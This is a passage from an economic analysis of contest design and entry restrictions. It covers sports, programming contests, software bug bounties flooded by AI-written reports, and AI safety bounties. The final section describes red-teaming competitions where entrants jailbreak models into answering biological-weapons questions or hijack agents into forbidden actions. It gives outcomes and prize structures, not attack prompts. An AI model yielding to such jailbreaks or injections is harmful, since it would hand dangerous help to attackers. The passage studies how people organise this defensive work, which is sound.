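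A star may also affect competitors who never face them. Marginal Revolution's *Shadow Effects of Tennis Superstars* (2023) quotes a study of men's tennis from 2004 to 2019, when the superstars were Djokovic, Nadal, Federer and Murray. Other top-20 players were less likely to win their matches in tournaments where these four took part, even in early rounds, perhaps because advancing only meant facing one of them later. But each loss is also an opponent's win, so match results alone can't show whether total effort fell.

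### Unequal opponents in darts

Darts lets researchers measure each opponent's performance separately, because the players take turns and can't interfere with each other's throws. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, used 4,776 professional matches played between 2010 and 2020 by more than 400 players. They measured performance by the average score per three darts over the first nine darts of each game, when both players are trying to score as many points as possible. They measured ability by a player's average over the previous two years.

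Tournament draws match stronger players with weaker ones partly at random, so neither chooses how unequal the match will be. The stronger player averaged 102.3 points and the weaker 97.6. When the ratio of their abilities was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between matches, the weaker player scored about 0.75 points less. The stronger player scored about 0.3 points more, although the usual account of discouragement predicts that stronger players will ease off too. March and Sahm's laboratory contests with the larger prize gave a similar result.

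Brox and Goller offer two explanations, and both fit the scores. Strong players may choke under the pressure of a close match, or they may try harder against a much weaker opponent because they would especially regret losing. Fehr and Schmid suggested regret as the reason strong entrants in Berlin bid so much. If regret is the cause, strong players put in more effort when the gap is wide, whereas if they choke, their effort may stay the same and they just play worse in close matches.

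Either way, the results give little support to replacing a strong player to make a match closer. If someone of the weaker player's ability took the stronger player's place, the estimates imply that the weaker player would score about 0.8 points more, or 98.4. Two players at that level total about 197, compared with nearly 200 for the unequal pair. This rough calculation assumes the effect is proportional to the gap, but the loss is more than three times the gain.

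Helping the weaker player looks more promising. The player who throws first has an advantage because they always have at least as many darts as their opponent in which to finish. Brox and Goller find that weaker players perform better when they start, especially in very unequal matches, and that stronger players perform no worse. Each player throws one dart to decide who starts, and the one closest to the centre of the board goes first, so starters may already be in better form that day. Brox and Goller adjust for ability, experience and each player's usual level, but can't fully rule this out.

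They also find that favourites play worse when their likely next opponent is strong, but that underdogs do not. They test this by comparing players who already know whom they would face next with players who must compete before that match is decided. The finding supports the explanation suggested for tennis. It also means that removing a superstar from a knockout could improve the favourites' play in earlier rounds, an effect that the calculation above leaves out.

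### More entrants in software contests

Online platforms run many similar contests, so researchers can compare those with more entrants to those with fewer. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, the data come from TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to solve problems.

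"Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests" reports that extra competitors reduced everyone's incentive to work but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort mattered more for problems with little uncertainty. For highly uncertain problems, extra entrants improved the overall result, as the theory of trial-and-error projects predicts. Extra entrants also weakened incentives less when the problem was more uncertain.

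A hypothetical example shows why the spread of results matters so much. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and increasing the number of entrants from ten to twenty lowers everyone's score by 2 points.

| Standard deviation of scores | Best of 10, above the old average | Best of 20, above the old average | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.6 | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| 10 points | 15.4 | 16.7 | +1.3 |

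The average falls by 2 points in both rows, but the best score rises when results vary widely. A sponsor who judged the larger field by its average entry would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

These findings concern how many people to admit. They don't show whether the organiser should exclude the strongest entrant, who is among the most likely to produce the best result. The effect of adding rivals can also depend on how many there already are. Brox and Goller cite a study of commercial logo contests (Gross, 2020) in which some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less so.

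### Who responds to extra rivals

In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (2016), Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants in 755 algorithm-writing contests. They related each person's score to the number of competitors and the person's skill rating. Contestants were assigned at random because, if programmers choose their contests, crowded ones might attract different people from quiet ones.

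Most people did worse when they had more competitors, but the most skilled did better. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the least skilled hardly responded, and the drop in performance grew with skill until near the top of the range, where the pattern reversed.

The earlier example with private abilities, where valuations run from 0 to 1, predicts the same pattern. Adding a second rival changes the effort of someone with valuation $v$ by

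$$\frac{2v^3}{3} - \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

At a valuation of 0.1, effort falls by a negligible 0.004, because weak entrants were already doing almost nothing. At 0.5 it falls by 0.042, the largest fall in the range, because entrants in the middle lose much of their chance of winning. At 0.9 it rises by 0.081, because the strongest entrants can still expect to win but now need to beat a better runner-up.

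How an organiser should handle a crowded field therefore depends on their aim. Cutting entrants at random would get better work from people of middling skill and worse work from the best. An organiser who will use only the winning program should be wary of such cuts, while one who wants many decent entries might accept them.

Adding a superstar is different from enlarging the field, because a larger field has a few more people of every level, while a superstar is one person whom nobody expects to beat. Babington and colleagues report that this study also found that star programmers discouraged less skilled ones, similar to the effect Brown found in golf. That supports part of the case for a ban, but the organiser would have to weigh it against losing the star's solution.

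Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that organisers can substantially change results by changing the contest rules. They base this on simulations of alternative designs, which are accurate only if people respond to a new rule as they did to chance variation under the old one. Programmers who learned that their platform excluded its best members might respond differently, for example by hiding their skill or leaving.

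### Contests with AI entrants

AI systems can now enter many online contests, and a strong one that is nearly free to run could discourage people much as a superstar might. Competition on Kaggle rose after ChatGPT's release, but that doesn't show how people respond when they know they are competing against an AI system.

Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, compared people and AI systems in a data-science contest that ran for ten days in October 2025. The contest's 17 challenges came from six industries and included predicting hospital readmissions and detecting insurance fraud. People could use any AI tools they liked. After the contest closed, the researchers ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help and worked out where each would have ranked.

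The best of these systems would have come ninth out of 29 teams. It scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median team scored 0.156. This gap reflects persistence as much as skill. Teams scored zero on any challenge they skipped, and the average among those who submitted something was always slightly above one half, so the low median suggests that many teams skipped most of the challenges. The leading AI systems had only ten minutes per challenge and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their ranking is a poor guide to how a current AI entrant would do.

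The AI systems joined only after the contest was over, so they couldn't have affected who entered or how hard anyone worked. The contest had more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people were on teams that submitted anything, so people also give up for other reasons. To measure how much AI entrants discourage people, researchers would need to run similar contests with and without them, tell people which kind they were in, and record how many submitted work and how long they spent on it. They would also need to decide what counts as an AI entrant, since people in this contest were free to use AI throughout.

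## Records of software bug bounties that restricted entry

Anyone can now ask a language model to look for flaws in software and send its answer to an organisation that pays for such reports. So many people have done this that in 2026 several well-known bounty programmes stopped paying, capped the number of reports or kept their best rewards for invited entrants. The organisers wanted fewer weak reports to read and weren't trying to make the other entrants work harder, so their records aren't a direct test of the exclusion principle. The records do show what organisers gain and lose by restricting entry.

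### How a bounty programme works

The organiser publishes a scope, which lists the products and types of flaw it will pay for, and usually a table of rewards. Someone who finds a flaw sends a private report with steps to reproduce it, and the organiser triages the report. At Google, according to Wang and colleagues, a security engineer checks the report first. If the engineer accepts it, a panel usually takes another two or three weeks to decide, and may still reject it. Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023, but most newcomers never find a flaw that Google confirms.

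Two people often find the same flaw. Apple pays only for the first complete report, which must include a reliable way to reproduce the problem, so the second person to report a flaw can still be paid if the first report was incomplete.

Smaller organisations often run their programmes through a platform such as HackerOne. The platform gives each researcher (anyone who sends in a report) a reputation score, which falls when an organiser rejects a report as invalid.

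A private bug bounty programme accepts reports only from people the organiser has invited, while a public one accepts them from anyone. Apple's was private until December 2019. MacRumors' *Apple Officially Launches Public Bug Bounty Program Covering All Apple Software* (2019) reports that Apple then opened it to everyone and raised the largest reward from $200,000 to $1 million. By the time Apple doubled that reward to $2 million, it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 people.

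### What higher rewards did at Google

In July 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws became common, Google raised the rewards in the programme that covers its websites and online services. The largest rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while those for the least important products hardly changed. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 confirmed flaws from 487 people.

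| Type of flaw | Confirmed per month, before | Confirmed per month, after | Rise in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% |
| Flaws from exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% |
| Flaws in the most important products | 0.3 | 3.3 | about 124% |

The overall rise of about 13 flaws a month is hard to attribute to the rewards. Wang and colleagues estimated any sudden jump in July 2024, beyond the existing trend, at 10 flaws a month, with a range from 8 fewer to 28 more. That October, Google also launched a separate programme with similar rewards for its Cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the flaws. The figures above include this programme. When Wang and colleagues exclude Cloud products, the overall rise disappears, though this may be partly because a large grant drew top researchers away in December.

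The rise in valuable flaws is more convincing. It remains when the Cloud products are excluded, and two other Google programmes whose reward tables stayed the same show no significant change. Still, the numbers in the last row are small, implying six flaws in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months. The newer reward table also defines its top tier differently, so some of the increase may come from how Google's reviewers labelled flaws.

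Wang and colleagues also calculate that doubling the average payment is associated with about 20% more flaws overall and more than twice as many from exceptionally good reports. These ratios are less reliable than the counts because better reports earn more, so the average payment can rise even when the reward table stays the same. The average payment rose by 76% in the two comparison programmes.

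After rewards rose, about as many newcomers arrived each month as before, but a small group of them found far more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had moved over from another Google programme. Returning participants also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme attracts both professionals, who go where the pay is good, and people who find a flaw by accident and will report it if the payment covers the trouble.

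If Google had closed the programme to newcomers in June 2024, it would have lost a productive group of participants. It received a better mix of flaw reports by paying more for the kinds it most wanted, without excluding anyone. The study counts only confirmed flaws, so it can't show whether higher rewards also attracted more invalid reports, the problem that later led other organisers to restrict entry.

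### curl and the AI-written reports

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that there are perhaps thirty billion installations of it, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A small team maintains it. From April 2019 researchers could earn money for finding flaws in curl through HackerOne, and the programme led to 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards.

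Stenberg has published figures on how many reports turned out to be real:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 13% |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 15% |
| 2025 | about half the 2026 rate | under 5% |
| 2026 | more than one a day by late spring | above 11% |

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes a range of two to eight hours of maintainer time per report. At that rate, each confirmed flaw would take 13 to 53 hours of work if 15% of reports are valid, and 40 to 160 hours if 5% are.

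False reports can take a long time to reject because language models write them well. In December 2023 someone reported a nonexistent memory error in curl, in clear English and with a proposed fix. The sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne, so screening by reputation would not have kept the report out. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, and closed the report only that afternoon, after repeatedly questioning the sender.

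The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted people who sent in whatever a model produced, since they lost almost nothing by sending a wrong report. This is plausible, but money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne found that report volumes at other open-source programmes that also paid, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

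When it ended payments, the project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell substantially, but GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as private comments and a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

After that, AI-generated junk was no longer a problem, even though people used AI for almost every report, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By late spring the project was receiving reports four to five times as fast as in 2024. Most still didn't describe a security flaw. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that about 43% described an ordinary bug. It also gives the 11% in the table as the confirmed share from one AI scan and notes that the year's average was higher.

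Ending payments may have driven away people who wanted quick money. But the project also changed platforms twice in about a month, and AI tools were improving fast, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Reports did return in large numbers, which shows that many people will look for flaws in curl without pay.

Pay may still matter. Most of the flaws they found were minor, and Google's data suggest that rewards matter most for valuable ones. The first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023 was reported without a bounty in September 2026, but it came from an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning tool. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts describe that report as excellent. A company testing its own scanner has reasons besides pay to look for flaws, which most independent researchers lack.

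Better reports also gave the maintainers more work. They can simply reject a false report, but a real flaw requires them to write a patch, find when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. In July 2026 the team accepted no vulnerability reports, and Stenberg found the break so restful that he would do it again. The break did not end the surge in reports. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 22 confirmed flaws for a single release in October.

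Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This also lets attackers see the flaws earlier. Stenberg accepts this risk because the flaws do limited harm and the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. The change does not turn reports away, and he expects each one to take as much work as before.

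Other open-source projects had the same difficulty. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, paused its payouts in 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had shifted. Node.js continued to accept reports but could no longer pay for them.

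### GitHub's two tiers

On 27 July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty programme into public and private tiers but kept paying rewards (GitHub, 2026). Anyone can still report to the public tier. People who have proved themselves can join the permanent private tier, which offers faster responses and much higher rewards.

| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
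| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

Before the change, the ordinary programme paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). So rewards stayed roughly the same for the strongest researchers and fell by at least half for everyone else.

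GitHub also limits people without a good enough record on HackerOne to four reports while they establish one. Four seems reasonable, because someone whose reports are valid half the time has a 94% chance of getting at least one valid report out of four, while someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time has a 19% chance. The limit also means that GitHub checks at most four reports from a hopeless entrant, unless they open new accounts.

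The private tier can give newcomers a reason to delay reporting a critical flaw, which GitHub would rather hear about at once. A newcomer who has found one critical flaw and seven minor ones would earn $10,000 for the critical flaw if they reported it before the others. They could earn $30,000 for it if they reported the minor ones first and quickly got into the private tier, though they would risk losing the reward to someone else in the meantime.

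GitHub's announcement mentions a growing queue but gives no figures for its length or for the share of invalid reports. GitHub also changed the rewards, the private tier and the reporting limit on the same day, so even good figures from later months wouldn't show which change mattered.

### Google's pause

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the notice on Google's rules page and a post in which the company blames automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then it is sending researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

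Google had tried a milder rule first. In March, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that the same programme would demand stronger proof from researchers. Evidently this didn't reduce invalid reports enough, though over the next six months AI tools also improved, and researchers who had lost rewards elsewhere may have turned to Google. The company also revised its rewards in other programmes that spring, raising the top Android reward to $1.5 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). It expected to pay more in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025, so saving money on rewards doesn't seem to have been the motive.

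### Apple's cap and the finding it blocked

Apple limits how many reports each researcher can have open at once. The *Financial Times* reported the cap in August 2026, and Apple confirmed it in a statement that 9to5Mac quotes. Apple attributed the change to the growing volume of AI-generated submissions and said researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time.

The cap kept Bynario, a small security company, from reporting a flaw that could have given an attacker full control of a Mac. The flaw was one of more than 50 that Bynario had found in macOS, the Mac's operating system, in three weeks using ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026 before it reached the limit. Apple had already fixed at least one of the earlier flaws, so the company had shown that it could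 find real ones. Apple contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* asked about the case.

It isn't clear how long the cap delayed a fix. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* identifies the blocked finding as CVE-2026-43760, which Apple fixed on 27 July. That may be the wrong flaw, because a timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* shows Bynario and others reporting CVE-2026-43760 before the fix, and MacRumors described Apple as still reviewing Bynario's submissions on 4 August.

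A cap on open reports hurts productive researchers most, especially when triage is slow. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days. If the cap were five and each report stayed open that long, a researcher could send about 20 reports a year and would need two and a half years to report 50 flaws. The cap gives researchers a reason to send their best findings first, but they can't know what they will find later. They can ask Apple to raise the limit, which should prevent most of these delays if Apple answers quickly.

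Under its published guidelines, Apple may also stop processing someone's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send ineligible ones, such as unvalidated AI findings. After more than two such pauses, it may remove them permanently. Even during a pause, Apple will process a report that proves the problem by capturing a Target Flag, a marker Apple has placed where only a successful attack should reach it. An engineer can check this proof quickly, so Apple has little reason to consider who sent it.

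Target Flags seem a better way to save triage time than a cap, at least for flaws that researchers can prove with them. They don't exist for every category of flaw, and someone at Apple still has to read the reports on the others.

### Why curl doesn't charge for reports

People have often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. In theory, a fee or penalty discourages people from sending doubtful findings. Stenberg considered the idea when he ended the bounty but decided that dropping the rewards was better.

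Most of Stenberg's objections to a fee are practical. Taking payments from people in many countries is complicated, and the project would have to deal with refunds, disputed card payments and complaints. A fee would save the team some time reading reports, but the team is already short of time and would have to spend some handling money. Stenberg also worried that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He hasn't ruled out charging one in the future.

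The last objection is stronger now that curl pays no rewards, because someone who reports a real flaw as a favour would lose money unless the project refunded the fee, and refunds are part of the work that Stenberg wants to avoid. A large company that already pays researchers around the world could manage this more easily, for example by deducting penalties from later rewards, but that would not affect people who never earn a reward.

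curl instead relies on embarrassment. The project publishes invalid reports, and bans and publicly ridicules people who submit AI-generated junk. This costs little to run, but it probably has little effect on someone who uses a pseudonym and doesn't plan to come back.

### Whom the restrictions keep out

Most of these rules work like the admission test for bounties described earlier, which compares the value of a person's reports with the cost of checking them. GitHub's limit, Apple's 180-day pause and curl's bans keep out people whose reports are usually wrong. Google's pause is cruder because it excludes everyone who reports product flaws to that programme, including the best reporters.

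GitHub pays its strongest researchers three to four times as much as everyone else for the same finding, which is the opposite of the exclusion principle. Apple's cap is the only rule here that holds back productive people more than others, and Apple evidently doesn't want that effect, since it offers to lift the cap. If Bynario can't report a flaw, nobody else has much more reason to look for it, and the flaw may stay in the software.

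None of these organisers has published data on whether a very productive researcher, or one with a better AI system, discourages the others. Such discouragement could occur where many people run similar tools on the same code and only the first report earns money. Stenberg warns researchers that a maintainer may already have seen their finding seven times. But if organisers banned the fastest researchers, the reward would go to the next person to report the same finding.

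Invitation-only entry would suit curl less well than some other programmes, because most of its reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before, often under pseudonyms. The team would have no basis for choosing whom to invite, and a list of past contributors would leave out most of the people who now report flaws. Allowing each newcomer a few trial reports, as GitHub does, would take more time to check but would let the team find out who is good.

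## AI safety bounties and red-teaming competitions

AI companies pay outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards, through bounties or through competitions with leaderboards and cash prizes. This is red-teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. For the most dangerous flaws, companies usually admit only people they have approved, while the largest competitions are open to almost any adult who registers. None of these organisers has published a test of whether excluding the strongest entrants raises total effort. But they pay entrants in different ways, and theory predicts that excluding the strongest would work better under some payment rules than others.

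### Bounties for approved researchers

The most valuable find in these programmes is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole set of questions it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to work on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI invited specialists it already trusted and let others apply with a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone admitted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies and their findings.

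OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme, with applications open at any time, and doubled the reward to $50,000. It is unclear from the announcement whether only the first person to succeed can earn that sum.

OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers problems such as AI agents that an outsider can reliably hijack, but not jailbreaks, for which researchers must apply to the private programmes. The largest reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify, which makes reports quick to check. If an attack works half the time, someone who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once, compared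 with 23% if it works one time in twenty.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. People apply to join, and those accepted get free access to a model with Anthropic's current safeguards. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from revealing who else is taking part.

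### A closed test and an open one

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty for invited researchers and a later challenge open to the public. Entrants in both tried to get past similar filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Active entrants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours of work | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
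| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Largest reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The public challenge attracted more work in a week than the bounty had in two months, although its average entrant worked for about 11 hours, compared with 16 in the bounty. Four entrants answered all eight questions, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged only one of their methods to be clearly universal.

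These results don't show that open entry finds more flaws for the same effort. Anthropic had changed the filters so that they refused fewer harmless questions, and an automatic grader gave people in the public challenge quick feedback. Chance could also explain the difference. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

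It's also unclear how much the money mattered. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day of the public challenge, and nobody answered all eight questions until the sixth. The prizes may have made participants work harder, but participants also had three more days to learn.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The security company Gray Swan held a much larger open competition in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as its main sponsor. Entrants tried to make AI agents do 44 forbidden things, such as revealing confidential information. They didn't know which company had made each model. A success against one model on one of these tasks counted as a break. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists several kinds of prize:

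| Prize | Total | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Ranking by number of different breaks, with ties decided by speed |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | A share in proportion to breaks |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for being first to complete a whole week's tasks on one model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
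| Newcomers' prizes | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new entrants to make a break |

Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people (about 8% of entrants) won money. The top ten won 31% of the prize money and made roughly 14% of the breaks. The person in fourth place won the most, $9,262, while the person in first place won $7,332.

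A later competition on the same platform had a smaller prize fund of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed over three weeks and made 8,648 successful attacks. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. On average, each of them made about 60 times as many attempts as each of the other 414.

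Barring all 50 would therefore have greatly reduced the number of successes, because the others would have had to do more than eight times as much to replace them. Barring one typical member of the group would have removed less than 2% of the successes, so a small increase by everyone else could have made up for it. Whether the others would have worked harder is unknown, because nobody varied who could enter.

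### First-to-find prizes

OpenAI's original bio bounty resembles a discovery race, so under the lottery formula, barring a strong team that wants to compete lowers total effort. But the formula probably exaggerates how much a strong team discourages others in these bounties, because it assumes that somebody always wins. In a hard bounty, often nobody does. Suppose A's and B's work during the bounty would produce $a$ and $b$ finds on average if neither stopped after the first. B's chance of being first is then

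$$\frac{b}{a+b}\left(1-e^{-(a+b)}\right).$$

The fraction is B's skill-adjusted share of the work, and the bracket is the chance that anyone succeeds. When success is unlikely, the whole expression is close to $b$, whatever A does. The table compares a hard task with an easy one, keeping each team's effort fixed.

| Chance of success alone | B is first, with A | B is first, without A | Anyone succeeds, with A | Anyone succeeds, without A |
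|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 4% | 3.8% | 4% | 13.6% | 4% |
| A 90%, B 60% | 27% | 60% | 96% | 60% |

On the hard task, B's average winnings from a $25,000 prize are $1,000 if A is barred and about $950 if A competes. Barring A therefore gives B very little extra reason to work, but B would have to work about 3.6 times as hard to make up for A's absence. Doubling the reward, as OpenAI did, doubles B's average winnings and keeps A in the contest.

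Anthropic's results suggest that universal jailbreaks are closer to the first row, at least against strong safeguards. Non-disclosure agreements may weaken discouragement further, because a particular strong team can't discourage entrants who don't know it is competing. Under the theory of private abilities, an organiser also has little reason to ban the strongest entrants.

### Shared pools and leaderboards

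In the 2025 challenge, the shared pools followed the lottery formula. Gray Swan gave the example of a $15,000 pool and 3,000 breaks, which makes each break worth $5. Suppose A makes 900 of them. If the organiser bars A, the remaining 2,100 breaks are worth about $7.14 each, which gives the others a reason to make more. But they would stop before replacing all of A's breaks. If they brought the total back up to 3,000, a break would again be worth only $5, and each of them would have a larger share of the pool, so an extra break would take more money from their own earlier ones.

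Gray Swan counted only the first 15,000 breaks toward its pools, and entrants made far more than the pools could pay for. Breaks beyond the limit earned nothing from the pool, so a fast team could use up places that slower teams would have filled.

Leaderboards are closer to an all-pay auction, because a higher score always gets a higher place. How much a dominant team discourages others depends on how the organiser divides the money. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition that paid $14,600 to the top seven, including $8,000 for first place and $3,500 for second. If one team was sure to win, barring it would raise the best prize available to the others by $4,500. In the 2025 challenge, the overall leaderboard paid $2,000 for first place, $1,750 for second and smaller sums down to hundredth, so barring the winner would have earned the runner-up only $250 more.

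The same competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had a $200 prize on each task for the shortest successful prompt, which others could take by finding a shorter one. With scoring this precise, an expert who submits a very short prompt early may discourage everyone else from trying if entrants can see the length they have to beat.

The 2025 leaderboard limited how many breaks could count, which made the strongest entrants look more alike. The top five each made exactly 924 breaks (44 tasks × 21 models), so they had probably broken everything that counted. More breaks couldn't raise their scores, and speed decided their places. In theory, capping effort can raise total effort by making a contest more equal, but here entrants could still compete on speed. That competition did little for an organiser who wanted a wider variety of attacks.

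The results of judged contests depend more on luck and the judges' taste. A small challenge at the DEF CON security conference offered four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel, and was meant to reward creativity and persistence over speed, according to Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*. OpenAI's open hackathon drew over 600 submissions, according to Holistic AI (2025), one of its ten winning teams. If entrants can't predict what judges will like, a strong team is less certain to win, and banning it is less likely to raise total effort.

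### Payment for each new flaw

Anthropic's current programme pays for every novel universal jailbreak. As with software bounties, excluding a strong team makes sense only if the team would mostly send duplicates, or if checking its reports would cost more than they are worth.

Counting breaks can make strong entrants seem more replaceable than they are. The 2025 challenge had 22 models and 44 tasks, and each combination of model and task was broken about 64 times on average. Without any one entrant, nearly all the combinations would probably still have been broken. But sponsors also want to learn about different methods, particularly ones that work widely. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of similar attacks that worked on several tasks and models. In each of the four groups that worked most widely, all the attacks came from one person, and that person was different for each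 group. If the organiser had barred one of those people, the competition might have missed that person's method.

Triage takes much more work in some programmes than in others. In the 2025 challenge, automatic judges checked most breaks and experts handled appeals. Anthropic's public challenge also used an automatic grader, and the company later found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result with an improved grader. An organiser with a grader that good can handle a large open field. Checking whether a jailbreak gives useful biological information may still require an expert, and there are few of them.

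Organisers could also make reports easier to check. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know a model's exact version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms asked for little more than the model's name. More questions may put people off, so Longpre and colleagues designed a form that shows some questions only when they are relevant. Better forms would help with sincere but incomplete reports, but would help less with people who submit whatever an AI system writes.

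### Why organisers keep people out

Anthropic says it restricted entry because it had limited capacity to handle reports. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that entry was by invitation so that the company could give timely feedback. An earlier announcement, *Model safety bug bounty*, also mentions refining the company's processes and says it planned to open the programme more widely later. In March 2026, people still had to apply.

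OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements why its bio bounty is private. Secrecy is a likely reason, since a published universal jailbreak could help people who want to cause harm. Excluding people keeps them from seeing the test questions and other people's findings, but they can usually still attack the model, because the bounties mostly concern models that the public can already use.

Limiting access to the model is a stronger reason to exclude participants when the model is more dangerous. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan runs private competitions for AI companies, and that some of these competitions use models without their usual safeguards. Gray Swan vets the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

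None of these organisers says that it excludes strong entrants to make the others work harder. They mostly choose people with good records. OpenAI's separate security bounty now goes further by rewarding people who keep contributing, with five loyalty tiers that carry increasingly large bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It also pays more for high-quality reports. These rewards are sensible if triage is the main expense, but they are the reverse of a handicap and may make the programme less attractive to newcomers.

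The newcomers' prizes in the 2025 challenge are the closest thing to an exclusion rule. People who had succeeded in earlier competitions couldn't win them, but could still compete for everything else. The prizes resemble a targeted prize for weaker entrants, but they made up only 3% of the money. Each newcomer earned theirs with a single break, so the prizes gave newcomers an incentive only up to their first break.

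Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing red-teamers has shrunk because testing AI agents takes more technical skill than testing chatbots did. In October 2026 the company relaunched its platform with challenges for beginners and a new $300,000 competition, and it also invites top performers to do paid testing work. An organiser trying to train more experts has little reason to exclude the ones it already has.

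A ban would also make the results less informative. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes these competitions as valuable for showing how defences hold up against determined attackers. Real attackers don't have to follow the entry rules, so barring the best red-teamers may make a model look safer than it is, even if everyone else works harder.

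### AI agents as entrants

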